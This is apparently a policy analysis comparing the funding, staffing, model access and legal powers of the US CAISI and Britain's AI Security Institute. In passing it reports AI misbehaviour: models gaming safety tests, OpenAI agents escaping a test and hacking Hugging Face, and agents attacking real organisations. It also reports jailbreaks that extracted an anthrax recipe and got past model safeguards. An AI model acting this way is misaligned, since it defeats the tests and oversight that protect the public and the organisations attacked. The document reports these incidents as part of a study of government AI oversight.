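IFP looks optimistic about how long cyber tests will last. It expects tests to "run for many years before needing major updates", which would let CAISI move staff from building tests to running them. But no model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles before April 2025, and a year later an early version of Mythos solved 73% of them. A newer version then cleared all of AISI's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year instead of nearly threefold, and the next models exceeded even that pace.

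Test awareness has also spread to Chinese models, where it rose from almost nothing to near American levels within a few months, according to Chow (2026) in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*.

Testing just before release may also be too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims would do harm during training or a company's internal tests. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise describes risks emerging during development. To examine a model at that stage, an office would need access well before the company had a product to sell.

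### What it would cost

Two American organisations that argue for a bigger CAISI have published estimates. The FAS memo proposes an annual budget of $67 million to $155 million, plus $155 million to $275 million to set the centre up. It assumes 80 to 150 technical staff, the high-security computing site, and extra duties such as emergency warnings to the president. The set-up cost is high partly because of the security, so a centre that never hosted a model's weights could be much cheaper.

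IFP's more detailed costing puts a limited CAISI at $26 million a year and a fully equipped one at $84 million. The limited version would run core tests on new models but skip many secondary duties. IFP interviewed people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its staffing figures with AISI's. It assumes that each post has a salary of $195,200 and a full cost of about $350,000. In the $84 million version, the four main areas of work come to $52 million, enough for roughly 150 posts, and the rest covers support staff, overheads, contractors and computing.

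Some of these assumptions are debatable. IFP uses one salary for all staff, which it concedes overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior engineers. It sets computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or about $5.7 million in the larger version. That may be too low, since testers told Axios that computing for bigger tests was becoming prohibitively expensive. IFP also lists no separate sum for a secure site like the one FAS wants. Both totals cover research and advice to government as well as testing, but even IFP's limited version would cost more than CAISI now receives.

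### How many evaluators?

The calculation below is illustrative. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts more than 30 systems studied over two years, so the example uses 15 releases a year. Every other figure is an assumption. The office tests each model in four risk areas, at nine staff-weeks per area. Safeguard testing takes another six staff-weeks, and set-up and reporting together take six more, for a total of 48 per model. Each evaluator has 40 working weeks a year after holidays, sickness and training.

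| Work | Calculation | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Testing new releases | 15 releases × 48 staff-weeks ÷ 40 | 18 |
| Replacing worn-out tests | 3 people × 4 risk areas | 12 |
| Secure computing and live monitoring | Fixed team | 6 |
| **Total** | | **36** |

At IFP's rate, these 36 people would cost $12.6 million a year, excluding computing and contractors. If each model took twice as many staff-weeks as assumed, the office would need 54 people.

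The average also understates the staff needed at peak times. Testing that takes 48 staff-weeks needs 12 people if the testing window is four weeks, but 24 if it is two weeks, which is more than the 18 on the testing team. Even if the office added people, a cap on use of the model could leave them with no tests to run.

With only 18 of the 36 staff, the office could still test every release if nobody replaced old tests or watched the running ones. The tests would soon become too easy, and the office would be as exposed as AISI was in July 2026. Alternatively, it could keep the six security staff and six of the test builders, leaving six people to test releases. They could examine five of the 15 models properly, or test all 15 with 16 staff-weeks for each. If they tested all 15, the office would still publish 15 reports a year, but after set-up and reporting there would be time for only about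 one risk area per model and no safeguard testing.

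## What became of the US federal testing centre?

The Commerce Department founded CAISI in November 2023 on President Joe Biden's instructions, and leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. Early on, the centre and the British institute jointly tested a model that was not yet on sale, according to NIST's list of the centre's news. The centre also drafted guidelines, and the Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting of an international network of similar bodies in San Francisco.

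The Trump administration kept the centre but changed its emphasis. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, he promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The standards had always been voluntary, so there were few limits to remove. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July 2026 that it was still testing frontier models much as it had under Biden.

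### Ten million dollars and a loan

In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 25 other organisations wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee. According to their letter (ARI, 2026), Congress had given NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement. Of that $55 million, $10 million was for the centre (CAISI), about half a percent of NIST's budget. The administration had proposed cutting NIST's overall funding, but Congress increased it.

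CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which federal agencies normally use to replace old computer systems. The loan is spread over two years and brings the centre's 2026 funding to about $15 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year, which is the appropriation without the loan. Comparisons with Britain's institute, AISI, differ for the same reason, with Transformer putting its funding at almost six times CAISI's and the Associated Press at about eight times.

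A loan is a poor way to pay for engineers because the centre needs them for longer than two years, and candidates with company offers will ask what happens when the money runs out. At the Institute for Progress's rate of $350,000 per post, $10 million pays for 28 people and $15 million for 42, if the centre buys no computing and hires no contractors. The illustrative testing programme in the previous section needed 36. If testing new models were all CAISI had to do, it could just about afford that programme with the loan, but not without it.

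It has much more to do. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends over 90 federal actions, and NIST (2026) told its advisory committee in March that the plan names NIST in more than 25 of them. NIST divides the work between CAISI and its much older Information Technology Laboratory. The tasks include:

- building and updating tests for national-security risks;
- evaluating Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points;
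- writing guidelines so that other federal agencies can test AI systems themselves;
- helping to set security standards for AI data centres.

Any one of these can occupy a small team for months. For the data-centre standards alone, NIST planned an industry workshop, a study of gaps in existing standards, a baseline standard with stricter additions, and listening sessions with companies and think tanks. A separate request for comment on the security of AI agents brought in about 400 submissions to read. NIST's official page also lists duties that have little to do with testing, such as tracking international competition in AI and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

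The White House could assign this work, but only Congress could appropriate money for it. Knill and colleagues' account of overload fits well, since each task is reasonable and none looks expensive on its own. Industry hostility is a weaker explanation, because the software company Workday and a software trade association signed the April letter, and OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

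### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, but the White House removed him four days into the job. Transformer reports that observers attribute his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on military use of its models. Mitchell's story first said that Burns would leave the centre altogether, but was later corrected.

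Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November CAISI's acting director was the head of NIST, who also had to run that $1.85 billion institute, of which CAISI is a very small part. Vacancies at the top probably hurt CAISI more than most offices, because its access to models depends on the goodwill of companies, which want to know whom they are dealing with and whether that person will still be there when the test ends.

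The technical staff seem to have been stronger than the turnover in leadership would suggest. Transformer described them in July as some of the best technical talent in Washington. They included Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI and was CAISI's head of AI safety. But people have since left the centre, and recruitment was already a concern in March, when NIST asked its advisory committee how to hire talented AI researchers faster.

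### What the companies let it test

By March 2026 CAISI had agreements with three frontier developers. The companies gave it access to models before and after release, and waived their terms of service so that its staff could try to get round the models' safeguards ("jailbreak" them). CAISI and the developers shared results in confidence. These terms are far better than those of the hypothetical Model Testing Bureau, which had only a customer account.

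The centre later announced agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft. Microsoft's announcement, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, describes joint work on testing methods as well as national-security evaluations. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the section of its website that described the agreements. The removal didn't itself cancel them, but it made it harder for outsiders to know which companies were co-operating, and on what terms.

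CAISI also chairs a government taskforce on national-security testing, known as TRAINS, whose members include the departments responsible for defence, energy and homeland security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce dates from the Biden years and was still growing in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. CAISI is small and can use the taskforce to draw on weapons expertise that it could not afford to hire.

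It is hard to tell how much the companies have learned from CAISI. OpenAI said that its work with the centre had yielded insights into two previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop. But Transformer looked at the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with its Mythos and Fable models, and found several vulnerabilities credited to AISI and none to CAISI. This suggests that the British testers were contributing more in mid-2026, though CAISI may have found vulnerabilities that the documents don't mention, because companies choose what to include and CAISI shares its results in confidence.

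### How complete was the halt to publication?

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the claim that the pause would last while the government implemented a new executive order.

Trump had signed that order on 2 June. It asks developers to submit new models for voluntary review. It also tells the Treasury Secretary and the directors of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring how good advanced models are at cyberattacks. These agencies decide which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. According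 to its official page, CAISI leads only on unclassified evaluations. The order therefore placed a central part of frontier testing, at least for cyber risks, under agencies other than CAISI.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the pause. On 26 June, Budd (2026) wrote to Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, who heads its Office of Science and Technology Policy, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. He didn't oppose the NSA's new role. He called the agency's expertise critical and wanted it to work with CAISI.

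The Associated Press reported in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". That is too strong. NIST's list shows at least five substantial publications after the June instruction:

| Date in 2026 | What CAISI published |
|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model |
| 23 July | Joint assessment with AISI of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model |
| 17 September | Assessment of the cyber abilities of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model |
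| October | Ten practices for handling incidents when companies train or test AI agents |
| 24 November | Draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its user |

Some of this work was quick. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to let anyone download its weights by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out one week after the release, so defenders had some warning before the weights were due. The GLM-5.3 assessment took about a month and ranked the model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

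CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the best public evidence of what the centre's engineers can do. Z.ai, a Chinese company, had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between those of two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI checked this with a private software test that it had written itself. GLM-5.2 passed 42% of the hidden checks and Opus 4.8 passed 61%. The gap was narrower on a well-known public test, where GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker at software engineering than even the older Opus 4.6.

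CAISI's engineers also ran GLM-5.2 on their own cloud servers and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set it up correctly. When they tested its safeguards, the model refused most openly malicious requests. It never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, presumably because their wording didn't sound criminal.

The report also gives results for American models. On a test of building such attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Opus 4.8 scored 38%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%. CAISI ran the American models with their outer safety filters off, but the refusals their developers had trained into them remained. So in the summer of 2026 the centre still had privileged access to leading American models and could publish at least some of what it measured.

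No assessment devoted to a new American model has appeared since June. The halt may not be the only reason. The stand-alone assessments NIST lists from between the renaming in June 2025 and the halt are also of Chinese models, and the agreements with American developers provide for confidentiality. The June instruction may have stopped forthcoming reports on American models, or it may have been a short general pause that officials lifted for Chinese models and guidance. NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment nine days after CAISI completed it, so any general pause was over by mid-July.

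National security is a reasonable ground for withholding some results. A report that a particular model can break into a particular kind of system shows attackers which model to steal or misuse. Budd accepted part of this argument and mentioned the risk that adversaries would steal American technology. The argument is weaker for open-weight Chinese models, because attackers can download and examine them. This could explain why the centre kept publishing reports only on Chinese models.

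But the government let CAISI's GLM-5.2 report rank American models by their skill at building attacks, so it evidently didn't regard every such result as too dangerous to publish. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash new cars, publish the data and set national standards. Critics quoted in the same story fear that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but without published results for new American models, outsiders have little chance of noticing if it does.

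### The June order against Anthropic

Three days after news of the publication pause broke, the US government took two of the world's most capable AI models off the market. Rasser (2026) gives the fullest account in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

On Friday 12 June, Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company would need a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, Americans included.

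The order followed a 24-hour scramble. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way to jailbreak the models, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. It remained unclear how serious the jailbreak was and whether anyone independent had confirmed it. Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

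The legal basis was also doubtful. The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and "deemed export" rules, which can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it. A *Harvard Law Review* analysis pointed out that when a foreigner sends a prompt to a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond any power Congress had granted. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the order.

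CAISI should have been useful here. A company had reported a flaw in another company's model, and the government needed to know whether the flaw was real, how much harm it allowed, and whether a smaller remedy would be enough. CAISI's agreements with developers exist to let it answer such questions, and it had apparently tested the model days earlier. Fall received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities and later held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials.

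Transformer nevertheless concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence. The decision came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while another White House official pushed for demands closer to Sacks's views. CAISI also played only a minor role when the administration first delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

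The order had enough force to shut both models down within hours, even though its legal basis was disputed. The Commerce Department also had engineers who could test the models. But no rule required Lutnick to ask for CAISI's findings before signing, or to explain a decision that went against them, and a bigger budget would not have changed that.

CAISI may have agreed with Amazon. NIST's list includes no report of the centre's test, so outsiders can't tell whether Lutnick ignored its evidence or acted on it. Acting quickly could also have been justified if the jailbreak gave strangers full use of a powerful hacking tool. Rasser grants that the government's technical case may have been sound, and notes that some people would call the order retaliation, given the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. He objects either way, because officials took one company's word over another's without a trusted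 process for checking it.

Rasser wants Congress to create a security review agency with graduated emergency powers, so that the government has options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. The industry might capture such an agency, or politicians might use it for their own ends. Rasser replies that the June episode already looked like capture, because an unverified claim from a private company decided what the public could use. That is a good argument for some formal process, but a less persuasive one for the agency, because officials who ignored CAISI could also ignore a new body unless the law made its findings hard to set aside. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that the administration's cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests undermine trust in its ability to oversee AI at all.

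### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a report by the news website The Information, cited by Reuters. The Information's sources also said that Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. That would have been around April, when the White House removed Burns.

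A White House official told The Information that the centre moved because co-ordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly and its leaders needed to be nearer to the people who make decisions about AI. Trump was reorganising those people at the same time. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported, and he put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of co-ordinating AI policy. The centre's latest name comes from "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

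The Associated Press described a less formal arrangement in November. Two former officials told it that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. The two accounts agree on the direction of the change but leave it unclear whether anyone has formally changed jobs.

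Supporters of the change argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. The June episode gives their argument some support, because the people who decided the matter were in or near the White House and CAISI was not among them. A testing centre that is not consulted could benefit a lot if its leaders worked close to the people making the decisions.

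If The Information's dates are right, Kratsios and Cairncross were already helping to manage CAISI in June, and Cairncross was one of the officials who weighed in on what to do about Mythos. Even so, the centre's findings seem to have made little difference. In November, the Associated Press still put the centre's allocation at $10 million.

The move also has drawbacks. A centre that already lacks a permanent director would have three fewer senior people to run tests and train recruits. Officials who report to the president's advisers may find it harder to deliver an unwelcome result, particularly about a company those advisers favour or dislike. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in these institutions. Companies may have similar doubts, since a developer that submits an unreleased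 model for testing wants to be sure the results won't be used in a political quarrel.

Meanwhile the centre's public work has shifted further towards guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) covers AI agents that take significant actions without being instructed to. It advises developers to monitor their agents, test their shutdown procedures and notify the government of incidents. All ten practices are voluntary. The centre's November draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), is open for comment until February 2027. Such documents can raise standards among companies that want to do well, but they give CAISI no way to find out what the others are doing. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By November his administration had not said how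 it would check compliance.

### Two bills

Congress has considered two ways to strengthen CAISI's position. The more modest is Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, which would establish the centre in statute and authorise $20 million a year. According to Transformer, a procedural rule prevents a bill from authorising more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which for CAISI was $20 million. The rule therefore blocked members who wanted an amount closer to $100 million.

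If Congress appropriated the full amount, CAISI would have a third more money than in 2026, or twice its appropriation without the loan. That is still less than the $26 million that the Institute for Progress estimates a limited centre would cost. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects the bill would let CAISI do roughly what it does now, "a little bit better, and a little bit more". The centre's legal status may matter more than the money, because a future administration could not abolish it as easily and candidates for its jobs could expect it to last. But writing the centre's existing duties into law would still leave developers free to refuse a test.

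The bill also orders a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers. Some members have discussed moving it to another department. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote economic growth, and that aim can conflict with delaying a profitable product. The Department of Energy has national-security expertise and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing, while the State and Defense departments know more about diplomacy and military uses. Any move would take time, and the centre would have to rebuild its working relationships while still short of staff.

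The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte drafted with the Democrat Lori Trahan, is much more ambitious. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI and move the centre out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department. CAISI would license and oversee private organisations that audit AI models, and frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor.

This would ease the staffing problem, because auditors can pay market salaries and CAISI would only have to check their work. It would also make some outside scrutiny compulsory for the first time. Under the draft, however, developers would not have to follow their auditor's recommendations, so a developer could keep a dangerous model on the market despite the audit. Auditors who depend on their clients for fees also have a familiar incentive to be lenient, and CAISI would need enough expertise of its own to notice when they were.

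By July 2026 the science committee had approved the smaller bill, but it had not become law. The larger one had lost most of its Democratic support because of a clause overriding state AI laws. Obernolte and Trahan had not formally introduced it and were trying to pass parts of it separately. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that hasn't become law by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

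Bullock thinks interest in a stronger CAISI could rise suddenly after "some scary thing happens". Edelman's theory also predicts that funding will follow a scare. There were several scares in the summer of 2026, including the incidents in which AI agents attacked real organisations during tests. By November, the visible federal response was a voluntary pact, a new force and a set of voluntary practices. Annual budgets change slowly, so the next appropriation will be a fairer test of the prediction.

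### Is CAISI hollow?

Whether CAISI is hollow depends on which of its tasks counts as the main one. It is clearly not hollow when it comes to assessing Chinese open-weight models, because it can download them without anybody's permission, it has produced careful reports within weeks, and the government wants to publish those reports. It is harder to judge on the job most people have in mind when they call it an oversight office, which is to find dangerous abilities in new American models in time for somebody to act.

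CAISI is short of money. Its $15 million for 2026 would cover a basic testing programme if the centre had few other duties, but it has many, and a third of the money is borrowed. Its staffing is also weak, including at senior levels. The centre has had no permanent director since July, staff have left, and three of its senior officials may be moving to the White House.

The centre's staff are skilled. The GLM-5.2 report shows that they can write original tests, run a large model and catch a developer's exaggeration. But the office is so small that a few resignations could remove most of its expertise on a subject.

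CAISI has better access to models than critics tend to assume. In the summer it could test leading American models with their outer filters off, and its agreements allow testing before release. But each company can withdraw, and the public has known less about who is taking part since the Commerce Department deleted its page on the newer agreements.

CAISI falls furthest short on authority. No company has to act on its warnings, and the June order showed that senior officials can shut down a model without giving much weight to the centre's evidence. For now, CAISI is a capable small laboratory but a hollow safeguard against dangerous American models. According to Reuters, it has a role in the administration's new framework for testing models before release. This judgement would need revising if a bad result there could delay a launch, or at least oblige a senior official to explain why it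 hadn't.

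## Why does Britain's AI Security Institute have more capacity, and where does its power stop?

Britain funded its AI testers before giving them duties. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and two months later it put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge. The taskforce had no statutory basis and only a loosely defined role. It spent its first months hiring researchers and working out how to test models, and in November Sunak turned it into the permanent institute now called AISI.

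AI companies played a part in the institute's origins. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces it to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them".

AISI has since kept the backing of three prime ministers from two parties. Under Labour's Keir Starmer, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also served as the prime minister's AI adviser. Labour changed the institute's emphasis but kept funding it. When it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name, it added a team to study criminal misuse of AI, according to Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. In Snowberg and Ting's model, a new government idles the most expert teams first. Labour could have done this to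 AISI when it took office in 2024, but it didn't.

### Hiring from the companies

AISI recruited several of its leaders from the companies it would test, so it had people who could judge later recruits. According to AISI, Leung had led OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, the interim director for much of 2026, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ.

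The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September that Leung had become vice-chair and taken a second role advising the prime minister's AI Taskforce. By November AISI had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Although its leadership changed a lot in one year, AISI, unlike CAISI, never had to share its director with a much larger organisation.

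Ministers also let AISI pay more than the civil service normally would. It has advertised technical posts outside the government's standard pay framework for digital staff, and according to the New York Times, the ceiling is £145,000 for everyone below the senior leaders. That was about $195,000 in May 2026, almost exactly the average salary that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, assumed for an enlarged CAISI.

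AISI's pay is still far below what the companies offer. Many of its staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars, and some call their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. A higher pay cap has probably made it possible for committed people to take the job, but the institute also depends on people willing to give up a great deal of money, and nobody knows how long it will keep finding them. The headcount looks stable. In October 2026 ministers described AISI's technical staff as "over a hundred", as its website had in June.

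### Eight times the money, or six?

AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year and says it also has long-term commitments. That is $88 million at the exchange rate the New York Times used in May, about $1.33 to the pound. How this compares with CAISI's funding depends on which US figure is used.

| CAISI's money in 2026 | Calculation | AISI's multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation only | $88m ÷ $10m | 8.8 |
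| Appropriation plus one year of the two-year loan | $88m ÷ $15m | 5.9 |

The second row matches the "almost six times" that Transformer reported. The first is slightly above the Associated Press's "about eight times", and a weaker pound or a rounder British figure would explain the difference. The lower multiple is a better comparison of what the two offices could spend in 2026, but it includes CAISI's loan, which runs out, so the higher one better reflects the funding each can count on.

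The New York Times reports £360 million of government backing for AISI alongside CAISI's $10 million for the year. The £360 million is more than five times AISI's current annual budget, so the ratio of 48 between the two figures, in the same currency, isn't a sensible comparison of annual funding.

Even the correct budget ratios leave out AISI's priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, through a national research network and a supercomputing programme. AISI doesn't own those machines and shares them with other researchers, but it can run large tests without paying for them all from its £66 million. Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. If so, AISI has a little under twice as much money per person as CAISI, a smaller advantage than it has in total money.

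The gap is likely to widen. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI. That would raise its annual budget from £66 million to £106 million if spread over three years, or to £90 million if spread over five. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) attributes a larger figure, £500 million, to the same Budget, but most of that is for other things, such as AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

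The increase came after a summer in which AI agents had attacked real organisations, which fits Edelman's prediction that funding comes after a scare. Unlike in his account, the new money was added to a budget that was already steady.

### What the capacity produces

AISI's best-known work is testing models before release. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and withheld it from the public, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Its testing also found the vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic credit to it in their safety documents.

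In May, AISI's safeguards team asked a chatbot, in various ways, for the ingredients of anthrax. When it refused, the team used its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts, until the chatbot produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The team also got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. It passes its findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. AISI says it has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

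AISI can do other work without developers' cooperation. It ran leading open-weight and closed models through cyber tests to measure how far the open ones lagged. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If AISI finds a dangerous hacking ability in a closed model during pre-release testing, defenders have perhaps half a year before something similar is free to download, and that period is shrinking.

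AISI also studied whether chatbots can change people's political opinions, and published the results in *Science*. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models, and researchers measured how far their views moved. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better prompting increased it by up to 27%. Both had a larger effect than tailoring the message to the person. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, which most voters never do, so the effect on a real election could be much smaller. Still, few government offices could afford an experiment of this size, and no company had to approve it.

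AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and has put more than £15 million into grants for outside researchers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results from many models for readers who don't follow each launch. The encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute* quotes AISI's December 2025 finding that AI systems were outscoring PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at lab work they previously couldn't do.

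AISI shares much of its research privately with particular agencies and companies, so its publications understate how much it does. The public also cannot check whether the unpublished findings were more alarming than the published ones.

### What happens when a company says no

AISI can ask a developer for an unreleased model but has no legal power to demand it. If AISI gets the model and finds a serious flaw, it can report the flaw to the company and to ministers, but it can't order a repair or delay the launch. No British law on frontier AI gives ministers that power either. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of a statutory right to models, of independent checks on companies' safety claims, of compulsory incident reporting and of any power to halt deployment.

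The committee, a cross-party group of MPs, calls AISI's work "invaluable" and warns that voluntary co-operation doesn't guarantee access, disclosure of incidents, or "action when public and company safety assessments differ". The last gap matters most. When AISI and a developer agree that a safeguard is broken, the developer has its own reasons to fix it. AISI's lack of power becomes apparent only when they disagree, or when fixing the safeguard would delay a valuable product.

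In April 2024, five months after the institute opened, Politico reported that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had still not let it test their models before release, although leading developers at Sunak's Bletchley Park summit had backed the idea of government testing. Access has improved a great deal since then, as the Mythos test shows, but the companies granted it without any change in the law, so they could withdraw it.

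It is also unclear how much AISI learns about how developers build their models. The institute says it has "privileged access to their development approaches", while the New York Times reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies share their general methods but not the details. That would be enough to test a finished model, but not to spot a problem while the company is still building it.

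AISI's access to models also depends on the US government. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The wording of the American order of June 2026 against Anthropic also covered British officials. AISI was testing Mythos 5 again in July, so any interruption was short. A longer one would have left the institute with staff and computers but no current Anthropic model to test, and a British statute could have done little to restore access.

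### The promised law

Labour promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models in its manifesto for the 2024 election, which it won. The new government repeated the intention in vaguer terms in that July's King's Speech, which sets out a government's programme. By early December 2026 it had still not introduced a frontier AI bill.

Pressure for legislation grew after July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to ministers about the incident. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), asks whether companies' voluntary commitments are still sufficient or whether the government is considering statutory requirements. On 23 September Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told another committee that the government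 was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

On 12 October, Kanishka Narayan came closer to a commitment in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), promising to "legislate wherever necessary" without specifying where that would be. He said that during the Industrial Revolution, Parliament passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them, so in 1833 it created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan drew the lesson that laws need expert institutions behind them. For frontier AI, Britain has the institution but lacks the law: the AI Security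 Institute has more than a hundred staff, but no equivalent of the factory acts to enforce. The same day, Narayan appealed to developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the only bill in progress that comes near the subject. It would set security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and IT contractors, and require the organisations covered to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government is considering whether that regime could also help it learn of serious AI incidents and near misses. This would fill part of one of the ten gaps the committee identified, but it would not entitle AISI to see a model.

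Even a decisive government would find it difficult to legislate. Most leading developers are based in the United States or China, where a British regulator would struggle to reach them. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then launch there late or not at all. Such a rule might also not have covered Mythos, which Anthropic showed to AISI but kept off the market. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no government can recall them.

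### Does weakness win co-operation?

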